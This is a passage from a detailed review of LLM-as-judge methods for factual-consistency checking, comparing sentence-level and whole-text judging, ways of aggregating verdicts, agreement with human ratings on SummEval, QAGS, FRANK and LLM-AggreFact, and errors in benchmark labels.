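Another objection is that a rating given without reasons doesn't show which sentence lowered it. This is easy to fix by asking the judge to explain its rating. In *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation*, Chiang and Lee (2023) found that allowing only a number was a poor choice, and that ChatGPT's ratings were consistently closer to human ones when it was asked to explain them. But an explanation of a whole-text rating doesn't guarantee that the judge looked at every sentence.

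Cui and colleagues also argue that ratings are too generous to machine-written text. Liu and colleagues found that G-Eval with GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores than human-written ones, even where human judges preferred the human-written ones. But a judge that favours machine-written text could also be too lenient with single sentences, which this experiment didn't test.

The best argument for ratings is that they can reflect how severe an error is. AMC penalizes the stray link in the Merson summary as much as naming the wrong player. A judge with a five-point scale can take off one point for a slightly wrong date and four for an invented crime. The drawback is that the size of each deduction is up to the judge, which may score the same error differently next time.

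The choice of scale also affects the result. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement between the average human and average model ratings with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 only if the ratings are identical, not just in the same order.

| Scale | All 150 items | 25 SummEval items |
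|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.582 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.463 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.567 |

The shortest scale did best overall, but its lead over 0–100 is small, and 25 items are too few to show much about SummEval on its own. The models' disagreement with each other is more striking, with a reliability of 0.573 on the SummEval items using the 0–5 scale, compared with 0.930 for the human panel. Li and colleagues did not test a yes-or-no scale, so their results can't show whether graded ratings are better than yes-or-no verdicts. They do cite earlier studies in which human raters were more consistent on fine scales than on yes-or-no ones.

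A sentence-level judge can also give graded verdicts. If a program reads the probabilities the judge assigns to "consistent" and "inconsistent" for each sentence, a doubtful sentence can count as 0.6 instead of 0 or 1.

### What one false sentence costs

AMC takes the mean of the verdicts, but there are other ways to combine them. With vᵢ for the verdict on sentence i, which is 1 for consistent, 0 for inconsistent, or a probability in between:

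- The mean is (v₁ + … + vₖ) / k.
- The minimum is the lowest vᵢ.
- All-or-nothing gives 1 if every vᵢ reaches a cut-off and 0 otherwise.
- A weighted mean is Σwᵢvᵢ / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ is the importance of sentence i.

The minimum and all-or-nothing are the same when the verdicts are yes or no. They differ for graded verdicts, as in the last row of this table, where the cut-off is 0.5:

| Candidate | Mean | Minimum | All-or-nothing |
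|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sentences, 1 false | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 sentences, 1 false | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 sentences, 1 false | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 sentences, 10 false | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdicts of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0 |

If the score is the mean of the sentence verdicts, one false sentence lowers it by 0.5 in a two-sentence answer and by 0.05 in a twenty-sentence one, although it may do as much harm in either. A model can therefore raise its score by padding an answer without fixing its errors. Adding eight correct sentences to a two-sentence answer with one false sentence raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9.

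Padding can't raise the minimum, but the minimum penalizes long texts if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 5% of consistent sentences, and its errors are independent. A faultless two-sentence answer then passes 90% of the time, and a faultless twenty-sentence answer only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The expected mean is 0.95 for both. The minimum also doesn't distinguish a text with one error from a text with ten.

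The geometric mean, the k-th root of the product of the verdicts, is a compromise between the minimum and the ordinary mean. For the verdicts in the last row of the table, it is 0.70. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) applies it to single claims and subtracts the result from 1, so a higher score is worse. If the evidence against any claim is at least as strong as the evidence for it, that claim's verdict is 0 and the whole response gets the worst score, 1. The score is very sensitive near that point. With nine claims at 0.9 and a tenth at 0.01, it is 0.43, but it jumps to 1 if the tenth falls to 0. The paper defends this behavior for audits, where one false statement may invalidate the entire text.

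### Mean and minimum in tests

Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, compared the two rules with SentLI, an entailment model. For each summary sentence, the model scores every article sentence, picks out the ones that most strongly support or contradict it, and judges the summary sentence again with those together as the premise. "Soft" aggregation then averages over the summary's sentences, and "hard" aggregation takes the minimum. Glover and colleagues reprint the results for their six datasets, in balanced accuracy (%):

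| Dataset | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 79.6 | 80.5 |
| XSumFaith | 62.7 | 64.2 |
| Polytope | 52.8 | 55.1 |
| FactCC | 86.1 | 83.3 |
| SummEval | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| FRANK | 80.4 | 78.4 |
| All six | 73.3 | 73.5 |

The overall difference of 0.2 points is negligible, and neither rule scores higher on every dataset. The two versions also differ in more than the rule. According to Schuster and colleagues, the soft version with this second look subtracts the probability of contradiction from that of entailment, while the hard version uses entailment alone. This probably explains the 1.5-point gap on XSumFaith, where most summaries are a single sentence and the two rules should give the same result. It may also explain some of the other gaps.

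Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, used the same two rules to study the human labels. Benchmarks usually define a summary as faithful only if every sentence is, which is the minimum rule. But raters often give one label to the whole summary, and they may pass one that is mostly right. Zhang and colleagues had five open-weight language models judge each sentence, and correlated both the minimum and the mean with the labels in four benchmarks. These are the Pearson correlations for the largest judge, Qwen3-32B:

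| Benchmark | Sentences per summary | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3.3 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| AggreFact-Other | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| DiverSumm | 8.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| HaluEval | 3.6 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

The mean did better than the minimum for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on each of the other datasets. Judge errors alone could produce this pattern, since they hurt the minimum more. Zhang and colleagues therefore labelled 492 sentences themselves and calculated how many errors a judge could make before the mean would overtake the minimum even with perfectly strict raters. All five judges made fewer errors than that. However, the calculation assumes that sentences and errors are independent, which they are not in practice, and more than half of the labelled AggreFact-Other sentences were fragments or too unclear to use.

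Their direct check is more convincing. They looked at summaries labelled "faithful" in which all five judges had failed the same sentence or sentences. They reread the sources and found that 61 of the 78 failed sentences they reviewed were unsupported. Such summaries made up 2% of those labelled faithful in AggreFact-CNN and 40% in AggreFact-Other.

Choosing a rule for combining verdicts by its agreement with human ratings can be misleading. If the raters overlooked isolated errors, a score that gives such errors little weight will agree with them better, even though it is no better at checking consistency.

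### Weighting by severity

Suppose a hospital summary has five sentences, one of which gives a drug dose. That sentence has a weight of 5 and the others have a weight of 1 each, for a total of 9. If only the dose is wrong, the weighted mean is 4/9, or 0.44. If only the ward number, in another sentence, is wrong, the weighted mean is 8/9, or 0.89. The plain mean is 0.80 in both cases.

The weights are hard to choose. If the judge sets them after finding an error, the score depends on how serious the judge considers that error, as a rating would. It is safer to have someone who knows the subject set the weights in advance for each type of content, such as doses, allergies and dates.

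In *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking long answers to veterinary questions, annotators label whether each claim has support and separately rate how much harm it could do. The method averages the support labels as yes-or-no votes, and for the harm ratings it uses a statistical model that allows for differences between raters. Keeping the two judgments separate makes it possible to change the weights later without checking every claim again.

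Even when a dangerous error is weighted heavily, a text with enough accurate sentences can still score well. The summary with the wrong dose would score 45/50, or 0.90, if it had 45 other sentences instead of four. If an error is unacceptable no matter how long the text is, a separate rule should fail any text that contains it.

### A gate, a ranking or a report

The all-or-nothing rule works best for a gate, which decides whether a text goes out at all. A gate on the mean, such as "at least 0.9", would let through a text in which one sentence in ten is false. Cui and colleagues in effect use the all-or-nothing rule to decide which candidates to rewrite, since they count any score below 1 as inconsistent, which included 286 of the 1,600 SummEval summaries. Because false alarms become more likely as texts get longer, a person or a stronger judge should check the failed sentences before the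 system rejects the whole text.

For ranking, the mean is more useful because it separates a text with one error from a text with five. It works best when the candidates are of similar length. When they aren't, the number of false sentences should appear next to the mean, so that a long answer doesn't rank higher just because of padding. Short texts also produce many ties, since a three-sentence summary can score only 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. Graded verdicts or severity weights can break some of these ties.

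A report on a whole system needs more than one number. If one answer has 1 of 2 sentences consistent and another has 19 of 20, their scores average 0.725, but 20 of the 22 sentences are consistent, or 0.91. *DisasterVLG* (2026), which tests descriptions of disaster images, reports both kinds of figure and notes that pooling the claims gives longer responses more weight. It also separates claims that contradict the reference from claims that only add to it, which a single consistency score combines.

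For most reports, the useful figures are the share of texts with no failed sentence, the share of all sentences that passed, and the number of contradictions. Texts with nothing to check (k = 0) have no score, so they should have their own line.

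## How closely judge scores match human ratings on summaries and factual claims

With sentence verdicts turned into scores, Cui and colleagues could compare DCR with the human ratings in SummEval and QAGS. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The table shows correlations with the human ratings, with G-Eval as the whole-text alternative:

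| Method and model | SummEval, Spearman | SummEval, Kendall | QAGS-CNN, Spearman | QAGS-XSUM, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCR, GPT-4 | 0.700 | 0.668 | 0.760 | 0.602 |
| DCR, GPT-3.5 | 0.592 | 0.563 | 0.648 | 0.573 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.507 | 0.425 | 0.685 | 0.537 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.386 | 0.318 | 0.516 | 0.406 |
| UniEval | 0.446 | 0.371 | 0.662 | 0.488 |

On SummEval, DCR's lead is much too large to be due to chance. Its leads on QAGS are less certain because each part has fewer than 240 summaries. DCR's correlation of 0.602 on 239 summaries has a 95% interval of roughly 0.51 to 0.68, which includes G-Eval's 0.537. With GPT-3.5, DCR did slightly worse on QAGS-CNN than UniEval and slightly worse than BARTScore, which uses no LLM judge.

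DCR also did well at telling paraphrases from non-paraphrases. With GPT-4, its AUROC was 0.823 on the Quora pairs and 0.792 on PAWS, compared with 0.777 and 0.693 for BERTScore. With GPT-3.5, it scored only slightly lower on both.

### Two ways of stating the same gain

The preprint's abstract gives DCR's improvement on SummEval as "+19.3% and +24.3%". These are absolute differences in correlation between DCR and G-Eval, both using GPT-4. DCR's Spearman correlation is 0.700, compared with 0.507 for G-Eval, and its Kendall correlation is 0.668, compared with 0.425. The relative gains are 38% and 57%.

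The abstract of the conference version gives relative gains of "+16.8% and +32.5%" (0.592 / 0.507 = 1.168 and 0.563 / 0.425 = 1.325). In that version, Cui and colleagues left the GPT-4 scores out of the main tables and compared DCR using GPT-3.5 with G-Eval using GPT-4. Between the two versions, the Kendall gain fell from 0.243 to 0.138 in correlation points, though a reader of the abstracts alone would think it had risen from 24.3% to 32.5%.

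Ties partly explain why the Kendall gain is larger than the Spearman gain. DCR gave the top score to about 1,300 of the 1,600 summaries. With so many ties, its Kendall's τ-b is close to its Spearman's ρ. G-Eval's scores are finer-grained, so its τ is well below its ρ. The Spearman figures are probably the fairer comparison.

### FineSurE, AXCEL and SEval-Ex

*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses a design close to DCR's. The judge receives the article and the summary, labels each summary sentence, and adds a short reason. The nine possible labels are "no error", "other error", and seven specific kinds of error, such as a wrong name or information from outside the article. The faithfulness score is the share of sentences labelled "no error", so no second model has to interpret the reasons.

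With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, FineSurE reached a balanced accuracy of 86.4% on single sentences in FRANK, a set of 2,246 news summaries in which people had labelled the errors in each sentence. Its scores for whole summaries had a Spearman correlation of 0.839 with the human ones, practically the same as the 0.834 of G-Eval, which rates the whole text at once. SummaC, an older entailment method that compares pairs of sentences, reached 0.814. FineSurE's advantage over G-Eval here is that it shows where the errors are.

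The choice of model made more difference. Balanced accuracy on sentences was 78.8% with GPT-3.5, 91.8% with GPT-4o and 92.0% with Llama 3 70B, an open model. These figures leave out answers in the wrong format, about 7% of GPT-3.5's and 2% of the others'. All the models were much worse at naming the kind of error. GPT-4o chose the same kind as the human labellers 53% of the time, averaged over the seven kinds, so a label such as "wrong name" is only a hint about what to look for.

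FineSurE can also check a summary for omissions, using a list of key facts that the summary should contain. On REALSumm, a set of 2,500 news summaries, its completeness scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.688 with human scores when people wrote the key facts, and 0.571 when GPT-4 extracted them. The correlation was 0.314 for G-Eval's coherence rating, which Song and colleagues used for comparison. FineSurE also clearly outperformed versions of G-Eval that they had adapted to rate completeness, which supports checking required facts one by one.

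*AXCEL* (Sreekar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) prompts a model to explain its reasoning and mark the exact words that are inconsistent, rather than whole sentences, using the same prompt for different tasks. It reports improving on the best earlier methods by 8.7% on summaries, 6.2% on free text and 29.4% on text generated from structured data. The abstract doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains, which, as DCR shows, can make a large difference.

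SEval-Ex, Herserant and Guigue's claim-level method, reached 0.580 on SummEval consistency. They describe this as state of the art, but their comparison doesn't include DCR, which had already reached 0.592 with GPT-3.5. Their result is still notable because they used an open model, which anyone with the hardware can run.

They also had a language model insert errors into SummEval summaries and measured how far the scores fell:

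| Inserted error | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong names | 0.964 | 0.529 |
| False order or cause of events | 0.970 | 0.328 |
| Invented details | 0.973 | 0.750 |

Invented details lowered the score least because the rest of the summary remained correct, even though a reader might well consider an invented detail as serious as a wrong name. This is another example of the padding problem with averaged scores.

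### Why these figures can't be ranked

The SummEval figures are 0.700 for DCR with GPT-4, 0.592 for DCR with GPT-3.5, 0.580 for SEval-Ex and 0.507 for G-Eval. They don't reliably rank the methods, because the methods ran on different models. Changing only the model moved DCR's figure by 0.108 and G-Eval's by 0.121, both more than the 0.073 gap between SEval-Ex and G-Eval. Sreekar and colleagues reran the older prompt-based methods with newer models, which is the right way to compare them but is uncommon.

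Correlations on FRANK depend heavily on how they are calculated. Song and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.828 between SummaC's scores and the human scores. When Glover and colleagues tested similar entailment methods on the same dataset, the highest Pearson correlation was 0.37. The difference most likely comes from how the summaries were grouped. FRANK combines CNN/DailyMail summaries, many of which are accurate, with XSUM summaries, most of which are not. If the two collections are pooled, a method can get a high correlation just by scoring CNN/DailyMail summaries higher than XSUM summaries.

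Prompts and tasks also matter. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compiled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human judgments, and tested 11 models on it. Where possible, they gave each model the same instructions as the human raters, and told it to answer without explaining. The table shows some results for the six models that most reliably gave a valid answer. The "single human" column shows how well one rater's answers matched the combined answers of all the raters.

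| Dataset | Measure | GPT-4o | Best of six models | Single human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Instruction following, ordinary cases | Kappa | 0.84 | 0.84 | – |
| Instruction following, adversarial cases | Kappa | 0.58 | 0.58 | – |
| Medical safety | Kappa | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |
| NewsRoom summaries | Spearman | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| SummEval, four qualities | Spearman | 0.35 | 0.54 | – |

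On QAGS, GPT-4o agreed with the majority about as well as a single crowd worker did, though the human figure is slightly inflated because the worker's own vote counts towards the majority. On medical safety, no model did better than chance, partly because many gave explanations instead of judgments, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced these invalid answers with random ones.

The SummEval row averages consistency with coherence, fluency and relevance. G-Eval, using the older GPT-4, averaged 0.523 over the same four qualities, so GPT-4o's 0.35 probably reflects the set-up rather than the model's ability. Bavaresco and colleagues also tried asking for reasoning first, adding examples and rewording the prompts, but none of these helped consistently. Chiang and Lee had found that explanations did help ChatGPT, so their effect seems to depend on the model and the task.

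In JUDGE-BENCH, all the models agreed better with non-experts than with experts on graded ratings. This may partly explain why QAGS, which has crowd ratings, looks easier than SummEval, which has expert ratings. The models also agreed better with people about human-written text than about machine-generated text, which is what consistency checks are mostly used for.

### Long documents and newer summaries

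SummEval, QAGS and FRANK consist of short news summaries. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, tested 11 automatic checkers on four collections of longer documents, including government reports, medical papers and meeting transcripts. The documents average about 1,000 to 7,500 words, depending on the source, and people had labelled the summaries by sentence or by clause. A checker's score for a summary was the average of its scores for the summary's sentences.

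Zhong and Litman ranked the 11 checkers on how well they judge sentences and on how well they score whole summaries, then correlated the two rankings. The Spearman correlation was 0.86 on LongEval and 0.72 on UniSumEval, where summaries vary a lot in how many errors they contain. On the other two collections, where fewer sentences are wrong, it was 0.51 and −0.11, neither statistically significant.

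The −0.11 comes from DiverSumm, which counts a summary as inconsistent if any sentence is. Bespoke-MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, ranked fourth of the 11 at judging DiverSumm's sentences (AUROC 0.765) but second to last at judging its summaries (0.619). If one sentence in a 15-sentence summary is false, small errors in the other 14 scores can easily outweigh that sentence's score in the average. Good sentence-level accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a useful average. For long summaries, Zhong and Litman recommend comparing scores with the share of consistent sentences instead of a yes-or-no label.

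False alarms were a bigger problem than missed errors. People had found errors in 392 of the 5,299 sentences in UniSumEval, while FineSurE flagged 1,129. Its detection rates for each kind of error imply that it caught about 285 of the 392, or 73%, and wrongly flagged about 840 sentences in which people had found no error. Its balanced accuracy was 77%, but about three out of four of its warnings were wrong by the human labels, because when errors are this rare, even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false warnings than true ones.

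UniSumEval also includes summaries from different generations of models. These are the Pearson correlations with the human scores, by the kind of model that wrote the summary:

| Checker | Older, non-LLM | Open LLMs | Proprietary LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| FineSurE | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| AlignScore, an entailment method | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

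The proprietary models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 2.1, all from around 2023. On their summaries, most of the checkers had no measurable agreement with people. This is partly a statistical effect, because even a good checker will have a low correlation if nearly every summary is almost free of errors. But the errors were also harder to see. One GPT-3.5 summary called the character Starrett Blade a space pirate, when in fact he hunts space pirates. This becomes clear only later in the story, and only two of the checkers caught the mistake.

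### Judges in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies of judges mostly deal with answers to questions. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, had 54 models compare 1,994 generated answers with reference answers. Three trained people had scored each answer 1 if it fully answered the question, 0.5 if it partly did and 0 if it failed or conflicted with the facts. Unlike the usual consistency check, this task counts omissions as errors. Each judge scored every answer twice, with the texts in a different order each time, and Han and colleagues averaged the two scores.

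The scores of 36 of the 54 judges had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. But correlation ignores a constant bias. In Han and colleagues' illustration, a judge that always scores 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. They therefore also calculated each judge's average kappa with the three people, who had an average kappa of 0.801 with each other.

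On this basis they put 27 judges in the top tier. They call 23 of these "human-like" because their agreement with people was within one standard deviation of the agreement between people. The other four agreed with the human raters at a level above that range. The top 20 judges had kappas between 0.765 and 0.813, so for this task the best models can stand in for an extra trained rater.

The tiers deserve less weight than the kappas because the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people. The published z-scores also don't fit the stated human average of 0.801, since Llama 3.1 70B has a positive z-score although its kappa of 0.798 is below that average. Newer or larger models were not always better. Llama 3 70B, from 2024, had the highest correlation, 0.880, while GPT-5's chat model had 0.809.

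Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DocScope*, tested more recent judges on three tasks for a benchmark of questions about long PDF documents. In the fact task, a judge had to label single facts as consistent or not when comparing a model's output with the evidence that people had marked. In the answer task, it had to decide whether a model's answer matched the correct one. In the region task, it had to decide whether the model had pointed to the right part of the page. The table compares the judges' agreement with the majority human label and the annotators' agreement with each other:

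| Task | Annotators' alpha | Best judge's kappa | Other judges' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region of the page | 0.53 | 0.821 | 0.631–0.791 |
| Single facts | 0.61 | 0.880 | 0.768–0.791 |
| Final answers | 0.89 | 0.946 | 0.920–0.933 |

Judges matched human ratings most closely where the annotators agreed most with each other. A judge can agree with the majority more closely than the annotators agree with each other, because a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes.

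Qwen3.6-Plus was the best judge of single facts, with a kappa of 0.880. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.77 and 0.79. Qwen3.6-Plus cost about $0.002 per question and GPT-5.5 about $0.032, so a higher price did not mean a better judge. Feng and colleagues used the same items to choose the best judge, so its lead may be smaller on new ones.

When Qwen3.6-Plus judged several facts in one call, its kappa fell from 0.880 to 0.827. Feng and colleagues suspect that the facts in a batch interfere with each other, as in the rubric research described earlier. They used the batch version in their benchmark because it was cheaper, and it still agreed with people better than the other judges did when they judged one fact at a time.

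### Checking claims against documents

The main public comparison for checking claims is LLM-AggreFact. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced it by combining ten existing datasets, and also presented a small fact-checking model that matched GPT-4 on them at a four-hundredth of the cost. The leaderboard's organizers later added an eleventh dataset. Each item has a document, a claim and a human label of "supported" or "unsupported", with no separate label for contradictions. Most of the claims are sentences that language models wrote for real tasks, such as summaries or answers to search queries, and nobody inserted errors on purpose. A checker's score is its balanced accuracy averaged over the eleven datasets.

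In mid-November 2026, the model nimble-v4-max had the best average on the leaderboard, 79.45%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report 79.51% for their company's system, which asks two or three models about each part of a claim and accepts a contradiction only if two of them agree. The 95% interval for that score is 78.47% to 80.53%, so the two systems are effectively tied.

"Decision models", which became common in 2026, hold the top five places on the leaderboard. They answer closed questions with a probability instead of writing text. Hobbs and Hinson used two such models, and each alone accepted about 89% of the supported claims but caught only about 67% of the unsupported ones. Their third model, a general-purpose one, was stricter. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it scored 79.63% with a single question per claim, while the full system scored 80.00%, a difference that could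 be due to chance. The full system wrongly rejected fewer supported claims than the third model alone but missed more unsupported ones. Two checkers with the same balanced accuracy can therefore suit different purposes, so both rates are worth reporting.

The best checkers still score below 80%. Some of the claims are hard, but a good part of the shortfall comes from human labels, many of which are wrong.

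### Errors in the human labels

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined a sample from 14 benchmarks, including all eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact. They first used a language model to remove claims that nobody could check, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where it is unclear what "this" refers to. This step removed about 42% of the examples. They also dropped claims copied almost word for word from the document, which left 1,749 items.

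Four language models then judged every item and gave reasons. If a model disagreed with the human label, and three LLM judges found its reasoning sound, two of the researchers reviewed the item. This left 344 items to review:

- In 117, the original label was wrong.
- In 159, the right label was debatable.
- In 68, the model was wrong.

Of the 1,749 items, 6.7% had wrong labels and 9.1% were ambiguous. Some ambiguous cases depend on background knowledge, for example that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United, and others depend on how exact a number has to be. The true rate of wrong labels may be higher, because this procedure can't find a wrong label that all four models agree with. The procedure may also favour the models somewhat, since the reviewers read a model's reasoning before deciding.

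Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items raised every checker's score by 8 to 13 points of macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels). MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter model fell from second of nine to fifth, although its score rose from 73.4 to 81.2. OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4 and moved into second place. MiniCheck's original advantage came partly from matching the original labels more often on ambiguous items.

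The errors are very uneven. The next table shows how many "unsupported" items each LLM-AggreFact dataset had in the sample before and after the review, beside the current scores on the full datasets:

| Dataset | "Unsupported" items, before and after | nimble-v4-max (%) | GauntletScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 47 → 21 | 67.6 | 76.45 |
| ExpertQA | 50 → 29 | 60.4 | 59.98 |
| TofuEval, MediaSum | 50 → 31 | 73.3 | 74.74 |
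| TofuEval, MeetingBank | 50 → 33 | 82.4 | 80.38 |
| ClaimVerify | 50 → 35 | 75.9 | 77.52 |
| LFQA | 50 → 41 | 89.0 | 89.33 |
| REVEAL | 50 → 42 | 89.0 | 90.63 |
| RAGTruth | 50 → 43 | 90.5 | 87.84 |
| WiCE | 50 → 44 | 87.1 | 81.94 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 50 → 46 | 80.2 | 80.89 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 50 → 49 | 78.6 | 74.95 |

nimble-v4-max averages 71.9% on the five datasets that lost the most "unsupported" items and 85.7% on the other six. Bad labels must account for some of the gap, but this comparison alone doesn't prove it, because difficult material could cause both human and machine errors. In the AggreFact-CNN sample, at least 15 of the 47 "unsupported" claims turned out to be supported. A perfect checker would disagree with those 15 labels, so its balanced accuracy would be at most (100% + 68%) / 2, or 84%.

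GauntletScore ranks first only because of the same dataset, AggreFact-CNN. Without it, GauntletScore averages 79.8% and nimble-v4-max 80.6%. Because the dataset's labels are unreliable, closer agreement with them is weak evidence of better checking, though Hobbs and Hinson may be right that their result there reflects strength on full-length articles.

Other researchers have found similar problems. Zhong and Litman cite an earlier estimate that at least 6% of the labels in AggreFact, the source of the CNN and XSum datasets, are the wrong way round. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a benchmark built by correcting an older dataset, DeFacto, whose human explanations often left out errors. A language model suggested further errors, and human reviewers discarded 181 examples because they couldn't tell whether the suggested error was real.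 Two people separately labelled 150 examples, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.73.

Seo and colleagues also found that adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved 11 of the 12 general-purpose models they tested. The criteria for "supported" and "unsupported" differ slightly between benchmarks, and it is easier to convey them to a judge with examples than with a general instruction. The small MiniCheck model lagged furthest behind the best judge on Hover and CoverBench, two sets of claims that require several steps of reasoning.

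Differences of a point or two on these benchmarks are therefore too small to be a basis for choosing a judge. Among the disagreements that Seo and colleagues reviewed, the label was clearly wrong more often than the model was. When a judge's verdict differs from the human label and the explanation with it is sound, someone should reread the document before counting the verdict as a mistake.

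## Whether the splitting itself improves agreement

DCR agrees with people better than G-Eval does, but the two methods differ in several ways. DCR splits the text, uses a different prompt and asks for yes-or-no verdicts, while G-Eval rates the whole text on a scale. DCR's higher correlations therefore don't show that splitting causes the improvement. Testing that requires changing only how much text the judge considers at a time.

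In favor of splitting, Cui and colleagues argue that people compare texts sentence by sentence before judging them overall, and that a model can get confused if it takes in too much at once. A judge that must write a verdict on each sentence is also less likely to skip one. Each failed sentence shows where an error is, and the score comes from counting verdicts, so the model doesn't have to come up with a rating.

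An example in *MiniCheck* shows how a judge can miss an error when it checks several facts at once. A summary sentence states that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the source interview, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labor. A judge could easily pass the sentence, since the expert does disagree with the airlines about labor. Breaking the sentence into four facts isolates the error, because one of them is that experts disagree about the weather. Sentence-level judging wouldn't be enough here, because only part of the sentence is wrong.

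### DCR against a whole-text prompt

To test whether splitting helps, Cui and colleagues compared their sentence-by-sentence prompt with one that also asks for a decision and reasons, but about the whole text. They measured precision, recall and F1, with "consistent" as the positive class. Precision is the share of texts judged consistent that really are, and recall is the share of consistent texts that the judge passes. Sentence-level judging had better precision and F1, but whole-text judging had higher recall on SummEval and QAGS-CNN.

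The number of texts that each prompt flagged as inconsistent shows where the difference comes from:

| Dataset | Texts | Flagged by sentence-level prompt | Flagged by whole-text prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 1,600 | 286 | 209 |
| QAGS-CNN | 236 | 111 | 68 |
| QAGS-XSUM | 239 | 86 | 90 |

On the first two datasets, sentence-level judging is stricter, as expected if one failed sentence is enough to fail a summary. Cui and colleagues prefer the stricter judge for safety. But a whole-text judge can also be strict if prompted to fail doubtful cases, so higher precision with lower recall may only reflect how strict each prompt is.

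The better F1 suggests that the splitting itself helps, but F1 is a weak test when most texts are in the positive class. *TRUE* counts 81.6% of SummEval summaries as consistent under its strict rule, so a judge that passed every summary would have an F1 of 0.90.

The counts of flagged summaries are better evidence for splitting. By the same strict rule, about 294 SummEval summaries are inconsistent. The whole-text prompt flagged only 209, so it was too lenient by that standard and must have missed at least 85. The sentence-level prompt flagged 286, so it could have caught nearly all of them. But we can't tell from the counts whether the 77 extra summaries it flagged were inconsistent by that rule.

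### Summaries with nothing to split

The summaries in QAGS-XSUM are typically one sentence long, so sentence-level judging and whole-text judging are the same thing there. If splitting were the main reason for DCR's lead over G-Eval, the lead should nearly disappear on this dataset. This table shows DCR's correlation minus G-Eval's:

| Model | QAGS-CNN, Spearman | QAGS-XSUM, Spearman | QAGS-CNN, Pearson | QAGS-XSUM, Pearson |
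|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.075 | 0.065 | 0.151 | 0.044 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.132 | 0.167 | 0.222 | 0.362 |

DCR's lead is about as large on XSUM as on CNN, though only the CNN summaries have several sentences to split. The XSUM lead must therefore come from the prompt or the yes-or-no format, which could also explain most of the lead on CNN. In the Pearson figures for GPT-4, the lead is clearly larger on CNN, so splitting may help somewhat. However, the human scores on CNN are also averages over sentences, which favors DCR's way of scoring.

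The format can matter a great deal. Suppose that people pass 81.6% of summaries and fail the rest, and that a judge scores every good summary above every bad one. If the judge answers only yes or no, its Spearman correlation with the human labels is 1. If it gives every summary a slightly different score, the correlation for a large sample is

ρ = √[3p(1 − p)]

where p is the share of summaries that people pass. With p = 0.816, that is 0.67. The judge makes no mistakes, but it ranks summaries that people rated the same, and the coefficient penalizes it for that. Real SummEval ratings aren't purely pass or fail, but most are at the top of the scale. DCR gives most summaries the same top score and G-Eval makes finer distinctions, so a good part of DCR's lead on SummEval could come from this effect.

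QAGS-XSUM also gives an idea of how much the prompt's wording matters, because its summaries left almost nothing to split. The sentence-level prompt flagged 86 of them and the whole-text prompt flagged 90, and nearly all of that difference comes from wording. The prompts may disagree on more than four summaries, since each could have flagged some that the other passed. But the net effect is small, and it goes in the opposite direction from QAGS-CNN, where the sentence-level prompt produced 43 extra flags. So splitting probably makes the judge stricter on longer summaries, even if it isn't the main source of the higher correlations.

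### From sentences to single facts

*MiniCheck* reports a more controlled test of a different step, splitting claims into facts. Most claims in its benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, are single sentences. The researchers split each claim into facts, usually two to four, checked every fact against the document, and accepted the claim only if all its facts passed. They left out one of the ten datasets because its claims were already single facts.

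Splitting the claims raised GPT-4's average balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6%, while the cost of checking about 13,000 claims rose from $107 to $212. Of the seven smaller checkers tested, four improved by 0.1 to 1.2 points and three got worse by 1.4 to 3.3. The paper estimates that splitting multiplies time and cost by two to four, depending on the dataset, and recommends against it until it clearly improves accuracy. Rewriting the claims to stand alone left GPT-4's accuracy at 75.3% and raised the cost to $161.

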